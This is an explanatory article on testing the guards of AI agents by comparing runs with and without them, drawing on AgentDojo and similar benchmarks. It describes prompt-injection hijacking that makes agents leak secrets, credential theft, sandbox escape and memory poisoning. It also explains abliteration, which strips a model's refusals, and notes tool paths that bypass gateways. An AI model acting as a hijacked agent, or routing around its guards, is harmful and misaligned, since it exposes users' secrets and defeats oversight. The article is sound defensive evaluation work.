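# Control arms in safety evaluations of AI agents: testing a guard by removing it

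## Agents, guards and the comparison without the guard

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to read files, send requests or run commands. Some of these actions can do harm, so developers add guards, which are components meant to stop an agent's harmful actions. To measure how much a guard contributes, evaluators run the same agent on the same tasks with the guard and without it. The runs without the guard are the control arm. If the agent leaks secrets and overwrites files about as often in both sets of runs, the guard contributes little, and any safety observed comes from something else.

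### One cycle of an agent

Most agents follow a simple pattern, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr describe in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The model starts with a user's task and a system message that sets out its role and tools. It reasons about the current state and proposes a tool call, giving the tool's name and arguments. A program around the model executes the call and passes the result back as new text. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit.

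That fresh text makes the agent vulnerable because the model receives the system message, user request and tool results as one long sequence of tokens, separated only by formatting markers. A sentence inside an email can therefore pass for an instruction. Exploiting this is called indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls a successful attack agent hijacking. Most of the experiments below use such attacks, but the comparison works just as well when a user openly asks for something harmful.

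Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, study a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service. While working, the agent reads a file in which an attacker has written an instruction to send the project's environment file, which contains a secret, to the same service. The model proposes a web request with the secret in its body, the surrounding program sends the request, and a confirmation comes back. The proposal is only text until the program sends it, so a guard can intervene before then.

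### Where guards sit

A defensive prompt works earliest, before the model has proposed anything. *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents in real operating systems, tested a written rule that requires the agent, before acting, to state the concrete effect of the requested action and whether it is harmful, and to refuse if it is. Such a rule depends entirely on the model complying with it. Filters that remove suspicious text from tool results are similar, since they also change what the model reads. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, contrast both with system-level defenses, which limit what the agent may do regardless of what it has read.

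A guard checks the model's proposed call before it is executed. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guard is a prompted model. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, unrelated or unsafe. An allowed action runs. Otherwise nothing happens on the computer, and the agent gets a short explanation and proposes again from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries. After a blocked call, the agent may therefore still find another way to its goal, harmful or not.

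Such a check can also consist of plain rules. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the rules on a separate machine, where a gateway verifies which user is asking and compares the call with a policy that the agent can neither read nor change. The gateway covers only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

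A sandbox limits what a tool call can do when it runs. Singh and Srinivasa's main version runs the agent's tools in a container that has no network access and makes protected files read-only. It can stop actions that a check on the wording of a call misses. In one of their tests, attempts to write to a protected file through an alias got past the guard but failed in the sandbox. But a sandbox with no network also blocks the legitimate status report, so Singh and Srinivasa add a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. Their mediator approved requests by destination alone, which let the uploads work again but also let the secret out in the attacked runs.

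All of this took place inside an outer container that stayed the same in every configuration, and Singh and Srinivasa credited none of their results to it. This containment protects the outside world from the test, and it stays in place whichever guard the evaluators remove.

### Scenarios, attempts and breaches

A *scenario* is one fixed test case, consisting of a task, an environment and, where there is one, an attack. The status report with the attacker's instruction in the repository is a scenario. An *episode* is one run of an agent through a scenario, from first prompt to end. Separating the two terms is useful because the same scenario can be run many times with different results. Usage varies slightly in the literature. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) defines an evaluation episode by its pairing of a user's task with an attacker's task, while CAISI calls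 that pairing a hijacking scenario.

An *attempt* is a tool call that would cause a forbidden effect if the program carried it out, such as the web request with the secret in its body. A *block* is the guard's decision to stop a tool call. If the model reads the attacker's instruction and declines by itself, that is a refusal, not a block. A *breach* is a forbidden effect that occurred, meaning the secret arrived or the protected file changed.

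*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defense against prompt injection, shows how much the definition of attack success can matter. Its strict measure requires the attacker's goal to be completed with the right arguments, which makes it close to a count of breaches. Its relaxed measure also counts attempts, including calls to the target tool that could not have done the damage because their arguments were wrong or missing. Blocks are a separate quantity, and a large number of them does not prove that breaches became rarer.

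Most papers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker achieves their goal. This equals the breach rate when that goal is the only forbidden effect being tested.

The *guarded arm* is the set of episodes in which the guard under test is active. The *unguarded arm*, or control arm, is a matching set that differs only in lacking that guard. Singh and Srinivasa's pilot ran seven attack scenarios twice in each configuration. With neither guard nor sandbox, 7 of 14 episodes ended in harm, compared with 2 of 14 with the guard alone.

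Comparing episodes with and without the guard is almost the only way to see the effect of a defensive prompt. The prompt never blocks a call, so there is no log of blocked calls. If it works, the model refuses more often, but someone who has only the guarded episodes cannot tell which refusals the model would have made anyway.

### What "load-bearing" means

A guard is *load-bearing* if its removal makes breaches more frequent. The claim is always relative to an agent, a set of attacks and the conditions of the test, and without those it has no definite content. The measure is a subtraction:

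**effect = breach rate in the unguarded arm − breach rate in the guarded arm**

A positive effect too large to attribute to chance supports the claim that the guard reduces breaches under those conditions. An effect near zero means that removing the guard made little difference, and a negative effect means that breaches were more common with the guard than without it. Dividing the effect by the unguarded breach rate gives the relative reduction.

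An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that evaluators have 200 attack scenarios and run each one once per arm.

| Invented example | Episodes | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded arm | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Guarded arm | 200 | 12 | 6% |

The effect is 30% minus 6%, or 24 percentage points. The relative reduction is 24 divided by 30, or 80%.

A guard's effect can look different when stated in percentage points than as a relative reduction. *LITMUS* reports that its defensive prompt cut attack success from 71.51% to 18.23% for an agent built on DeepSeek-v3.2, and from 40.64% to 9.97% for one built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop is about 53 points for the first and 31 for the second, which makes the prompt look far more useful on the DeepSeek agent. But the relative reduction is roughly 75% for both, because the DeepSeek agent's attack success rate was also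 higher without the prompt. The point difference is the number of attacks per hundred that the guard makes harmless, and the relative reduction is that number as a share of the attacks that succeed without the guard. Readers can calculate both if a report gives the raw rates with and without the guard.

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) shows that a guard's effect can depend heavily on the agent. The study ran its own attacks on 27 attacker tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with simulated office, travel and banking tools, with an enforcement layer off and then on. Attack success fell from 47.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku combined, and from 76.8% to 47.3% for Grok-4. The layer helped in both cases, but someone who deployed it with Grok-4 based on the other agents' results would face far more successful attacks than expected. The tasks also matter. On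 the study's own task set, attacks on Grok-4 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the layer on.

### Where the design comes from

Testing an agent without its guard serves the same purpose as the untreated group in a controlled medical trial, which shows how many patients would have recovered anyway. Agent evaluators can match the two arms more closely than doctors can, because they can start a scenario from an identical state in both arms, while a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. *RAIL Guard* (2026) ran the same 400 scenarios on the same four models under every condition, for 1,600 episodes per condition. Without a guardrail, 10.6% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 8.1% with a check on text alone. The match is still not perfect, because a model can act differently on two runs of the same scenario.

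Machine learning has its own version, the ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time and see what gets worse. *SecureGARD* (2026) tests a rule-based guard for tool calls by removing four components in turn, with the same test cases, model settings and limit on tool calls each time. Removing the rule that ties every state-changing action to the user's original goal raised attack success the most, to 1.7%. Researchers can use these results to rank the guard's parts, but they need a separate arm to measure how often the attacks would succeed with no guard at all.

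*MAS-Guard* (2026), a guard for single agents and groups of agents, includes a control arm with no guardrail, and the comparison shows that its parts differed widely in effect. The component that protects individual agents cut attack success from 44.6% to 15.0% on one benchmark. The fixed checks on routing, format and capabilities alone lowered the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%, though they may well be worth having for other reasons.

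### AgentDojo, then and now

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did more than any other benchmark to make this comparison routine for agents. It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. After each run, short deterministic programs inspect the state of the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

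They then attacked GPT-4o with and without several defenses. They presented the attack text as an important message from the user, asking the agent to do the malicious task first. With a detector that scans tool results and aborts the run when it finds an injection, attack success was 8%, but false alarms made the agent much less useful for ordinary tasks. With a tool filter, attack success was 7.5%. The filter has the model pick the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data, which helps because many user tasks only read data while the attacker needs to write it. The filter cannot help when the user's task already requires the tools the attacker wants, which was true in 17% of the cases.

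The paper gives two figures for undefended GPT-4o under this attack: 47.7% in its comparison of models and 57.7% in its comparison of attack wordings. The filter's effect is therefore about 40 or about 50 percentage points, depending on which figure is the baseline. Either effect is large enough to support the conclusion, but for a weaker guard, the choice of control arm alone could have determined whether it looked good or useless.

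The software makes the comparison easy to repeat. On its package page, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues show a single command with separate options for the model, attack and defense, so an evaluator can drop the defense and leave the rest unchanged. The benchmark has also grown, to over 900 task pairs according to Hofer and colleagues. CAISI fixed bugs and added attacker goals such as running a malicious program and sending phishing emails. The UK government's evaluation suite includes the benchmark as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*.

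Researchers in 2026 still use AgentDojo much as its designers intended. *StepGuard* (2026) inserts a guard model before each tool execution and measures both attack success and completed user tasks. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, ran a DeepSeek model on 24 AgentDojo tasks, first without a controller and then behind two execution controllers. The attacker achieved 4 goals in the runs without a controller, and both controllers blocked all of the attacker's calls.

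Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's original attack text succeeds only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, which leaves a guard almost nothing to prevent. New attacks can be much more effective. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote some for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate in the workspace environment rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. AgentDojo's environments and scoring are still a sound base for a control arm, but evaluators will usually need stronger attacks to learn anything about a guard on a recent model.

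## Why a low breach count proves little by itself

Zero breaches in hundreds of attacks on a guarded agent doesn't show that the guard works, because the agent might have been just as safe without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as safe without a guard against AgentDojo's original attack text. Almost any guard added in that test would have resulted in close to zero breaches, including one that passed its unit tests but could never fire.

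### Six explanations for no breaches

A breach count may be low because the model itself refused the attacks. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks who authorized a tool call and where its data came from, and also reports attacks run without the guard. In 46 of these unguarded runs, the attack was fairly open about its purpose. The model refused in 24, did the legitimate work but dropped or rewrote the harmful step in 10, and carried out the attack in 12. In another 52 unguarded runs, which hid the attack in routine wording, the model refused 9 times and the attack succeeded 23 times. The two sets used different scenarios and judging methods, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But a guard that did nothing would have appeared to stop about three quarters of the open attacks.

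The agent may also be too weak to carry out the attack. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) tested Llama3-8B in only two of AgentDojo's four environments. In the other two, the model often failed at the attacker's task even when given it as an ordinary user request. Larger models can fail for trivial reasons. Llama3.3-70B often wrote tool calls with small formatting errors, such as a missing closing brace, that the surrounding program could not parse, and a malicious call with such an error does no damage even without a guard.

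A breach count can be low because the attack text never reached the model. Zhang and colleagues ran the same model on two agent platforms, in 12 scenarios built around business tasks such as refunds and mailbox cleanup. On OpenCode, where their guard could only record what it found, the agent made the call being tested at least once in every scenario. On DeepSeek Harness, where the guard could block calls, it did so in 2. However, the instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's context had reached OpenCode but not DeepSeek Harness, so Zhang and colleagues do not present the difference as the guard's effect.

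Another layer may have stopped the attack, possibly by accident. In *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (2026), Roy Belio of Red Hat ran an agent's commands in a container whose main process had every Linux privilege. Belio expected at least some attempts to gain administrator rights to succeed, but all eight failed. The commands arrived through a remote login to an ordinary user account, whose processes do not inherit the container's privileges. "Nobody designed it this way", Belio writes. Anyone testing a new guard in that container could easily have credited the guard with eight failures that were due to the account's limited privileges.

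A breach count may be low because the scoring rules missed the harm. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies agents that read engine sensors and decide on maintenance. One attack in the paper distorts the readings so that a healthy engine seems close to failure. Its success rate against an agent with no defense was 0%. That agent had scheduled an overhaul in response to all 300 queries even without an attack, and the scoring rules never counted that answer as harmful, so the attack had nothing to change. When Arunkumar and colleagues added a decision rule to the prompt, the same attack succeeded 54% of the time. From the scores alone, the undefended agent would seem safer.

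Finally, the guard may have worked. The guard that He and colleagues built reruns the agent on a toned-down copy of the tool results and blocks any call that the agent no longer proposes. They attacked Gemini-2.5 Flash in 882 AgentDojo cases with text posing as an important message from the user. The attack succeeded in 33% of cases (about 291) without a defense and in none with the guard. The 33% is the reason to credit the guard here, since any of the other five explanations could also have produced the zero.

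### What the unguarded arm can and cannot separate

A guarded agent may have no breaches because the model refuses the attacks, the agent is too weak to carry them out, the attack text never arrives, or other protective layers stop them. If evaluators remove only the guard, these causes remain. If they were enough to prevent every breach, the unguarded arm has no breaches either, and the difference between the two arms is zero. Evaluators then have no evidence that the guard works, even if they don't know which cause prevented the breaches. If the model refuses only half of the attacks by itself, those attacks fail in both arms and add nothing to the difference.

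This subtraction only works if the cause is present in both arms. The missing instruction in the AGATE study affected only one platform, so subtracting 2 from 12 would have credited the guard with the effect of a delivery failure. The two arms must also use the same test cases. Zhang and colleagues report 152 runs without their guard on 76 attack chains and 252 monitored runs on 63 scenarios. These sets don't match, so they cannot serve as the two arms of a comparison.

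A scorer that cannot detect the harmful effect is harder to deal with because it reports zero breaches both with and without the guard, whether the guard stopped every attack or none. The results look the same as those of a model that always refuses.

A scorer that detects only some breaches can be worse, because it can show an effect that does not exist. After Zhang and colleagues narrowed what an agent could execute in one deployment, the number of attack chains that took effect through a read channel rose from 3 to 8. They lack matching counts from before and after, so they do not claim that the restriction moved five attacks from one channel to the other. But if attacks move like this, a scorer that checks only executed commands will record a fall in breaches and miss the new ones in the read channel.

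Evaluators have to check the scorer separately. They can cause the forbidden effect with a script and see whether the scorer records it. They can also give the agent the attacker's task as a plain user request, as He and colleagues did with Llama3-8B. If a breach follows and the scorer records it, the agent is capable of the attack, the tools work and the scorer can detect the result. If the scorer records no breach, they at least know that the problem lies somewhere other than the guard.

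### The unguarded arm has to produce breaches

A guard cannot prevent more breaches than would have happened without it. Since the guarded breach rate cannot fall below zero, the effect can never exceed the unguarded breach rate:

**effect ≤ breach rate in the unguarded arm**

In the invented example, the unguarded breach rate was 30%, which was high enough for the guard to reduce it by 24 points. If the unguarded arm has no breaches, the measured effect is zero whether the guard is perfect or useless.

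This happens to real defenses in the results that He and colleagues report for Gemini-2.5 Flash. The table gives the success rates of two attacks, a well-known one called Combined and the important-message text, on that model and the same 882 cases.

| Defense | Combined | Important message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 32.99% |
| Spotlighting | 0.34% | 34.81% |
| DataSentinel | 0.11% | 26.08% |
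| PromptArmor | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AttriGuard | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, DataSentinel tries to detect injections, and PromptArmor has a language model delete them. Under the Combined attack, the success rate was below 2% with each of the eleven defenses in the study, and also with no defense. The defenses differed under the important-message attack, where Spotlighting had no measurable effect for this model, DataSentinel helped only a little, and PromptArmor and AttriGuard stopped nearly all attacks.

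He and colleagues suspect that developers trained recent proprietary models on the old attack wordings, making them resistant to those wordings. The open Llama3.3-70B was more vulnerable than Gemini to the Combined attack (9.64%) but less vulnerable to the important message attack (22.11%). Averaged over the study's four attacks, the undefended rates were 16.9% for Gemini and 15.5% for Llama, which makes the two models look equally easy to attack. An evaluator who relied on that average would not notice that half of the attacks provided almost no evidence about a guard on Gemini.

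Drug researchers call the missing property *assay sensitivity*. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline issued in the US by the FDA, defines it as "the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment" (quoted by EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, 2024). If every patient in a trial would have recovered without the drug, the trial lacks this ability, however good the drug is.

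The problem is most dangerous when researchers compare a new drug with an established one and leave out the placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on trials of migraine prevention, points out that if the established drug happens not to work in the trial, even an inert treatment will seem just as good. The usual argument for leaving out the placebo is that a new drug that does as well as a proven one must also work. Turner and Tramèr reply in *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* that supposedly proven drugs often fail to beat a placebo, which they blame on trials that lack assay sensitivity rather than on the drugs.

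Comparing a new guard only with an established one has the same flaw. On Combined, Spotlighting would have looked roughly equal to PromptArmor. An unguarded arm would have shown the evaluators that there were no breaches to prevent.

High breach counts do not have this problem. If breaches occur while the guard is on, the guard failed to stop them, and this is clear even without a control arm. He and colleagues let an attacker who knew the defense refine the attack text up to 200 times on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. Against Gemini, attack success rose from 0% under fixed attacks to 82% with MELON, 30% with PromptArmor, and 6.6% with AttriGuard. So even when the unguarded arm has many breaches, a zero in the guarded arm applies only to the attacks that the evaluators tried.

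One way to get enough breaches is to keep only the scenarios in which the unguarded agent fails. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 late candidates on two platforms, kept the 14 in which the attack succeeded at least once, and reported the other six as negative results. Selecting scenarios this way is reasonable, but the same runs should not double as the control arm. Some of those attacks will have succeeded by luck, so the unguarded rate would be too high. Fresh runs in both arms avoid this problem. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some of their runs, several differences between the platforms reversed.

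### A zero that follows from the definition

*ConfGuard* also reports a breach count of zero that hardly depended on the experiment. Part of the guard compares the agent's maintenance decision (maintain now, inspect or do nothing) with the decision that a fixed rule derives from the sensor data, and rejects the call if the two differ. The attack is text planted in a maintenance manual, which can mislead the model but cannot alter the sensor data. Arunkumar and colleagues count the attack as successful if it makes the agent's decision differ from the rule's. The guard rejects every call that meets this condition, so it stops every successful attack by definition.

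The measured rate was 0.00 on 300 attacked queries, compared with 0.29 for the same prompt without the guard. Arunkumar and colleagues say that this result is true by construction and that it would be misleading to present it as an ordinary experimental result. The test could have found a fault in the software, such as a malformed call that the guard could not read but the agent's program carried out anyway. The model wrote no malformed calls in 8,400 attempts.

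The unguarded arm is still useful here because it measures the problem that the guard removes. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test with five open models. With the guard, all five had an attack success rate of zero. Without it, the rate ranged from 1.3% for Phi-4-14B to 31% for Llama-3.1-8B. The guard therefore had more than twenty times as many attacks to stop on the Llama agent as on the Phi agent, a difference that can't be seen in the guarded results alone.

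But even with a control arm, a count of zero doesn't cover attacks that the definition of a breach leaves out. When the planted text changed the part number, the technician or the service window instead of the maintenance decision, attacks succeeded 16% of the time with the full guard and 18% without it. The sensor attack is a fairer test because the guard could fail against it. That attack succeeded 12% of the time with the full guard and 54% without it.

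### Models with their refusals removed

An evaluation that uses a strong model may not record any breaches. Before the main experiment, Red Hat's Belio tried several models on the attack prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all of them. With either model, an unprotected agent would presumably have looked as safe as a heavily protected one.

Belio solved this by using a version of Qwen3.5-35B whose refusals someone had removed through abliteration. Abliteration starts by running a model on harmful and harmless prompts and recording its internal activations. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing that direction from the model's weights, without retraining, leaves a model that complies with nearly everything. Belio's version cooperated with every prompt.

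The experiment tested an OpenClaw agent, a general-purpose assistant with tools, with 91 attack prompts at each of three levels of protection. At the lowest level, the tools ran in the same place as 22 sensitive settings, including passwords and keys. The middle level moved the tools into a separate container without those secrets and restricted its network access. The highest level added a classifier that screens incoming text for prompt injections.

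| Attack type | No controls | Sandbox and network limits | Classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Poisoning the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

No credentials leaked with all the protections on, but the sandbox had already reduced the leak rate to zero before Belio added the classifier. The classifier did appear to help against encoded instructions and sandbox escapes. No layer reliably stopped memory poisoning, because the agent is supposed to write to its own memory.

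The percentages are rough because 91 prompts spread over 15 kinds of probe leave only about six per probe. The fall from 11% to 0% could come from a single prompt. Memory poisoning became more common when Belio added the classifier. Chance is a more likely explanation than the classifier, which filters incoming text, and chance could also account for some of the improvements. The large drops in credential theft are more believable, partly because the mechanism is clear: the secrets were no longer where the tools ran.

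A critic can object that all this measures the guard on a different agent from the one people will use. For a guard that checks or confines tool calls, the breach rate is roughly a product:

**breach rate = share of episodes with an attempt × share of those in which an attempt gets through**

Abliteration pushes the share of episodes with an attempt towards 100%, so evaluators can measure how many attempts get past the guard. But if the deployed model refuses every attack in the test, it makes no attempts, and the guard has no effect on that agent under those attacks. Multiplying the deployed model's attempt rate by the guard's failure rate on the abliterated model may underestimate the breach rate, because an attack that fools a strong model may also be better at getting past the guard.

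The altered model may also be a worse attacker. Belio warns that abliteration degrades reasoning and increases hallucination, although the post also cites a claim that one version of the technique causes no capability loss. A confused agent is easier to stop, which makes the guard look more effective than it is. Defensive prompts, by contrast, will look useless when tested on a model that has lost the ability to refuse.

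Guards exist for the cases in which the model fails. A model's refusal of 91 known attack prompts is weak evidence that it will refuse the next one, as the newly written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. Companies also often replace their models, and a sandbox may outlast several of them.

 

For a guard outside the model, then, testing with an abliterated model is a useful way to measure how much protection is left if the refusals fail. But measuring how many breaches the guard prevents on the deployed agent today requires a comparison using the deployed model. Red Hat's post recommends testing both the real model and the infrastructure behind a compliant one. For hijacking attacks, evaluators can often produce breaches without changing the model. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, switching the attack from Combined to the important-message text raised the unguarded success rate from 0.23% to 33%.

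## Removing the guard and nothing else

Once the unguarded arm produces breaches, evaluators can compare it with the guarded arm, but they can attribute the difference to the guard only if nothing else changed. Guards usually come with other changes, including extra sentences in the prompt, error messages, retries and sometimes network rules. Attacks perfected on the unguarded agent also complicate the comparison, because they were developed without having to get past the guard.

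### Drawing the boundary

Before switching anything off, evaluators should write down which components count as the guard. The check itself counts, but a sentence in the system prompt that announces the check, the message the agent gets after a block, and a firewall rule from the same installation script could each be included or left out.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) show how much this choice can matter. Their software replays 15 fixed actions through an agent program and records which of them a guard checks. One guard, a gateway between the agent and its tool servers, checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP when used alone, and two direct network connections went out unchecked. When Toyoda and colleagues added a rule blocking all other outgoing traffic, the two connections failed, although they still never passed through the gateway. Evaluators who removed the gateway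 and the rule together would wrongly credit the gateway with blocking those connections. They can remove either the gateway alone or both together, as long as they report which they removed and leave the outer containment in place.

The same study helps identify attacks that a guard cannot stop. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. A simple gateway checks one of them, and the permission system built into an agent program checks five. Five paths escape every guard that works outside the operating system's kernel, including background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them ends. These findings come mostly from analysis, because the test actions cover only four of the 15 paths, but the test runs matched the analysis for the actions they covered. With both a permission system and a gateway active, the guards checked every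 tool call, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and reading credentials, took effect unchecked.

If a scenario's attack uses a path the guard doesn't check, removing the guard will change nothing. Evaluators can find this out in advance with a short replay without a language model. The replay can't show that the guard makes good decisions, though, because a path counts as checked if the guard merely had the opportunity to decide.

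### What has to match

Everything outside the boundary should be the same in both arms.

| Must match | What a mismatch could do |
|---|---|
| Model version | One version may refuse attacks that another carries out |
| System prompt | Safety instructions in only one arm act as a second guard |
| Tools and their descriptions | An agent cannot misuse a tool it lacks |
| User's task | A vague request can make the agent easier to hijack |
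| Attack text | A different wording can change the success rate many times over |
| Step budget | An agent that runs out of steps cannot finish the attack |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes the agent's choices more variable, and a short output limit can cut off a tool call |
| Starting state | A file left over from an earlier episode can decide whether the attack works |
| Scorer | Stricter rules in one arm change the breach count without any change in behavior |

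The wording of the task is easy to overlook, but Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and asks the agent to do whatever a document says. A provider can also update a hosted model without changing its name, so alternating episodes from the two arms is safer than finishing one arm before starting the other. For software they run themselves, evaluators can follow Toyoda and colleagues, who use a digital fingerprint to fix the exact version of the agent program, the guard, the test actions and the monitoring software.

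A comparison can be unfair even when both arms use the same scorer. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both to run the guard and to judge the results. The judge applied the same criteria in both arms and agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases. But an agent that follows the guard's advice may produce what the judge prefers, so judging with a different model would make the result more convincing.

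Random seeds, tool order and variation in the provider's servers can make two episodes differ even when the arms are perfectly matched, which is a reason to repeat episodes.

### Switching it off and checking the logs

The simplest way to remove the guard is with a single setting that the surrounding program reads at the start of each episode, so that both arms run the same code. Evaluators then need evidence that the setting worked. If the guard crashes at startup, the guarded arm becomes a second unguarded arm, and the comparison will show no effect even though the guard may work well when it runs.

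Before every run, Toyoda and colleagues send one action that the guard's policy must deny. The run starts only if the guard refuses the action and the refusal appears in its log. They warn that a container can be running before its guard is ready. In the unguarded arm, evaluators can send the same action and check that it goes through and that the guard's log stays empty. Both tests should take place outside the episode, where the agent cannot see them.

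After the run, the log for each guarded episode should contain a decision for every call that passes through the guard. Toyoda and colleagues compare the guard's log with a separate record from the operating system's kernel, and they accept a denial only if the kernel record shows no trace of the action. An evaluator without a kernel record can at least check the final state of the files and accounts.

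### Two designs that vary only the guard

*StepGuard* runs the same agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the same tasks, tools and sampling settings, and changes only the guard.

| Benchmark | Measure | No guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | Attack success | 21.2% | 9.3% |
| AgentHarm | Malicious score | 22.8 | 3.4 |

AgentDyn's tasks are longer and more open-ended than AgentDojo's, and in AgentHarm the user openly asks for something harmful. The paper's headline figure is a 77.3% reduction in mean attack success across AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The reduction was about 95% on AgentDojo and about 56% on AgentDyn, so the guard was far less reliable on the more open-ended tasks.

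One row of the same comparison has no proper control. Meta-SecAlign-70B had an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo, but it is a model trained to resist injections, whereas the other defenses are guards added to the Qwen agent. Swapping Qwen for Meta-SecAlign changes the model as well as the defense. A proper control would be the same 70B model without the security training.

*RAIL Guard* compares four conditions. The first has no guard. In the second, a check of the agent's written answer determines whether its tool call may run. The third checks the tool call itself, and the fourth also sends the agent feedback so it can revise its plan. Every condition uses the same neutral system prompt, temperature and output limit. The table gives the percentage of unsafe tool executions.

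| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Text check | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Tool-call check | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Tool-call check with feedback | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

The text check cut unsafe executions by 70% for Claude but by only 8% for Gemini. *RAIL Guard* attributes the difference to Claude usually making no tool call when it refuses in its written answer.

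The study reports 1,600 runs per condition, or 400 per model, but every rate for a single model is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits 250 runs, not 400. Perhaps the rates cover only the scenarios that annotators had labeled unsafe. That would not bias the comparison, since all conditions use the same scenarios, but the evidence would come from about 1,000 runs per condition instead of 1,600.

### How a guard leaks into the rest of the run

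A guard can change an agent's behavior without blocking anything. For example, the agent may act more carefully if the system prompt mentions a monitor. If evaluators leave that sentence in the unguarded arm, they are testing an agent that has been falsely told it is monitored. Deleting it removes both the check and the warning. Either version is defensible, and evaluators who want to separate the two effects can run both alongside the guarded arm.

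Block messages are a larger leak because they tell the agent what to do next. The guard that Naik and colleagues built sends the agent a corrective message, for instance that a required user ID is missing, and allows up to two retries. One of its three checks looks for tools that the agent should have used but skipped. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guard turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and broke 2 of the 429 that had succeeded. But 398 of the 580 scenarios contained no attack or malfunction, and "failure" often meant a wrong or missing tool call. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the corrective messages rather than from blocking. Removing the guard removes both, so the two-arm comparison can't separate their effects.

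The last two conditions of *RAIL Guard* separate the effect of the check from that of the feedback. Adding feedback lowered the unsafe rate from 7.7% to 7.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.614). The agents revised their plans only 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe tool call. Most of the measured benefit in that study came from the check, though 31 revisions are too few to show that feedback never matters.

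Retries also use up the agent's steps. If an agent has 15 steps and uses six retrying calls that the guard blocked, it may run out before it completes either the user's task or the attacker's. In the timing test in *StepGuard*, the agent averaged 4.22 checked calls per task with StepGuard and 5.86 with another guard, ShieldAgent-THU. The step limit should be the same in both arms and high enough that few episodes reach it, and evaluators can count the episodes that do.

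Delay is usually a smaller problem. StepGuard added about 600 milliseconds per call, or 2.5 seconds per task, which was 7% of the total task time. The delay could still matter if a login expires or the episode has a time limit. The simplest fix is to add the same delay to the unguarded arm.

Some guards hide tools from the agent. The tool filter in AgentDojo works this way, and it changes the agent's plan before there is any call to block. An agent that can't see the email tool may give up, or it may try to send the message through a command line. The tool list is part of this kind of guard, so it has to differ between the two arms. Evaluators should still record the full list for each arm to check that the guard hid only the intended tools.

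### Three kinds of control

*Full removal* takes out the guard along with its messages, delay and retries. It shows what would happen if a company stopped using the guard. For most evaluations, this is the control to run first.

*Log-only mode* keeps the guard running but lets every call through. The agent still has to wait for the guard and reads any prompt text that comes with it, but never gets a block message. Comparing this arm with the guarded arm isolates the effect of acting on the guard's decisions. The guard has to finish each decision before the call goes ahead, or the delay disappears too. A defensive prompt has no log-only mode, and the closest equivalent is neutral text of about the same length.

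A *dummy guard* blocks calls at random, at the rate at which the real guard blocked them. It shows whether the guard picks out harmful calls or merely gets in the way. Getting in the way can be surprisingly effective. If a dummy blocks 5% of calls and an attack needs four calls in a row, the chance that at least one of them fails is

**1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%**

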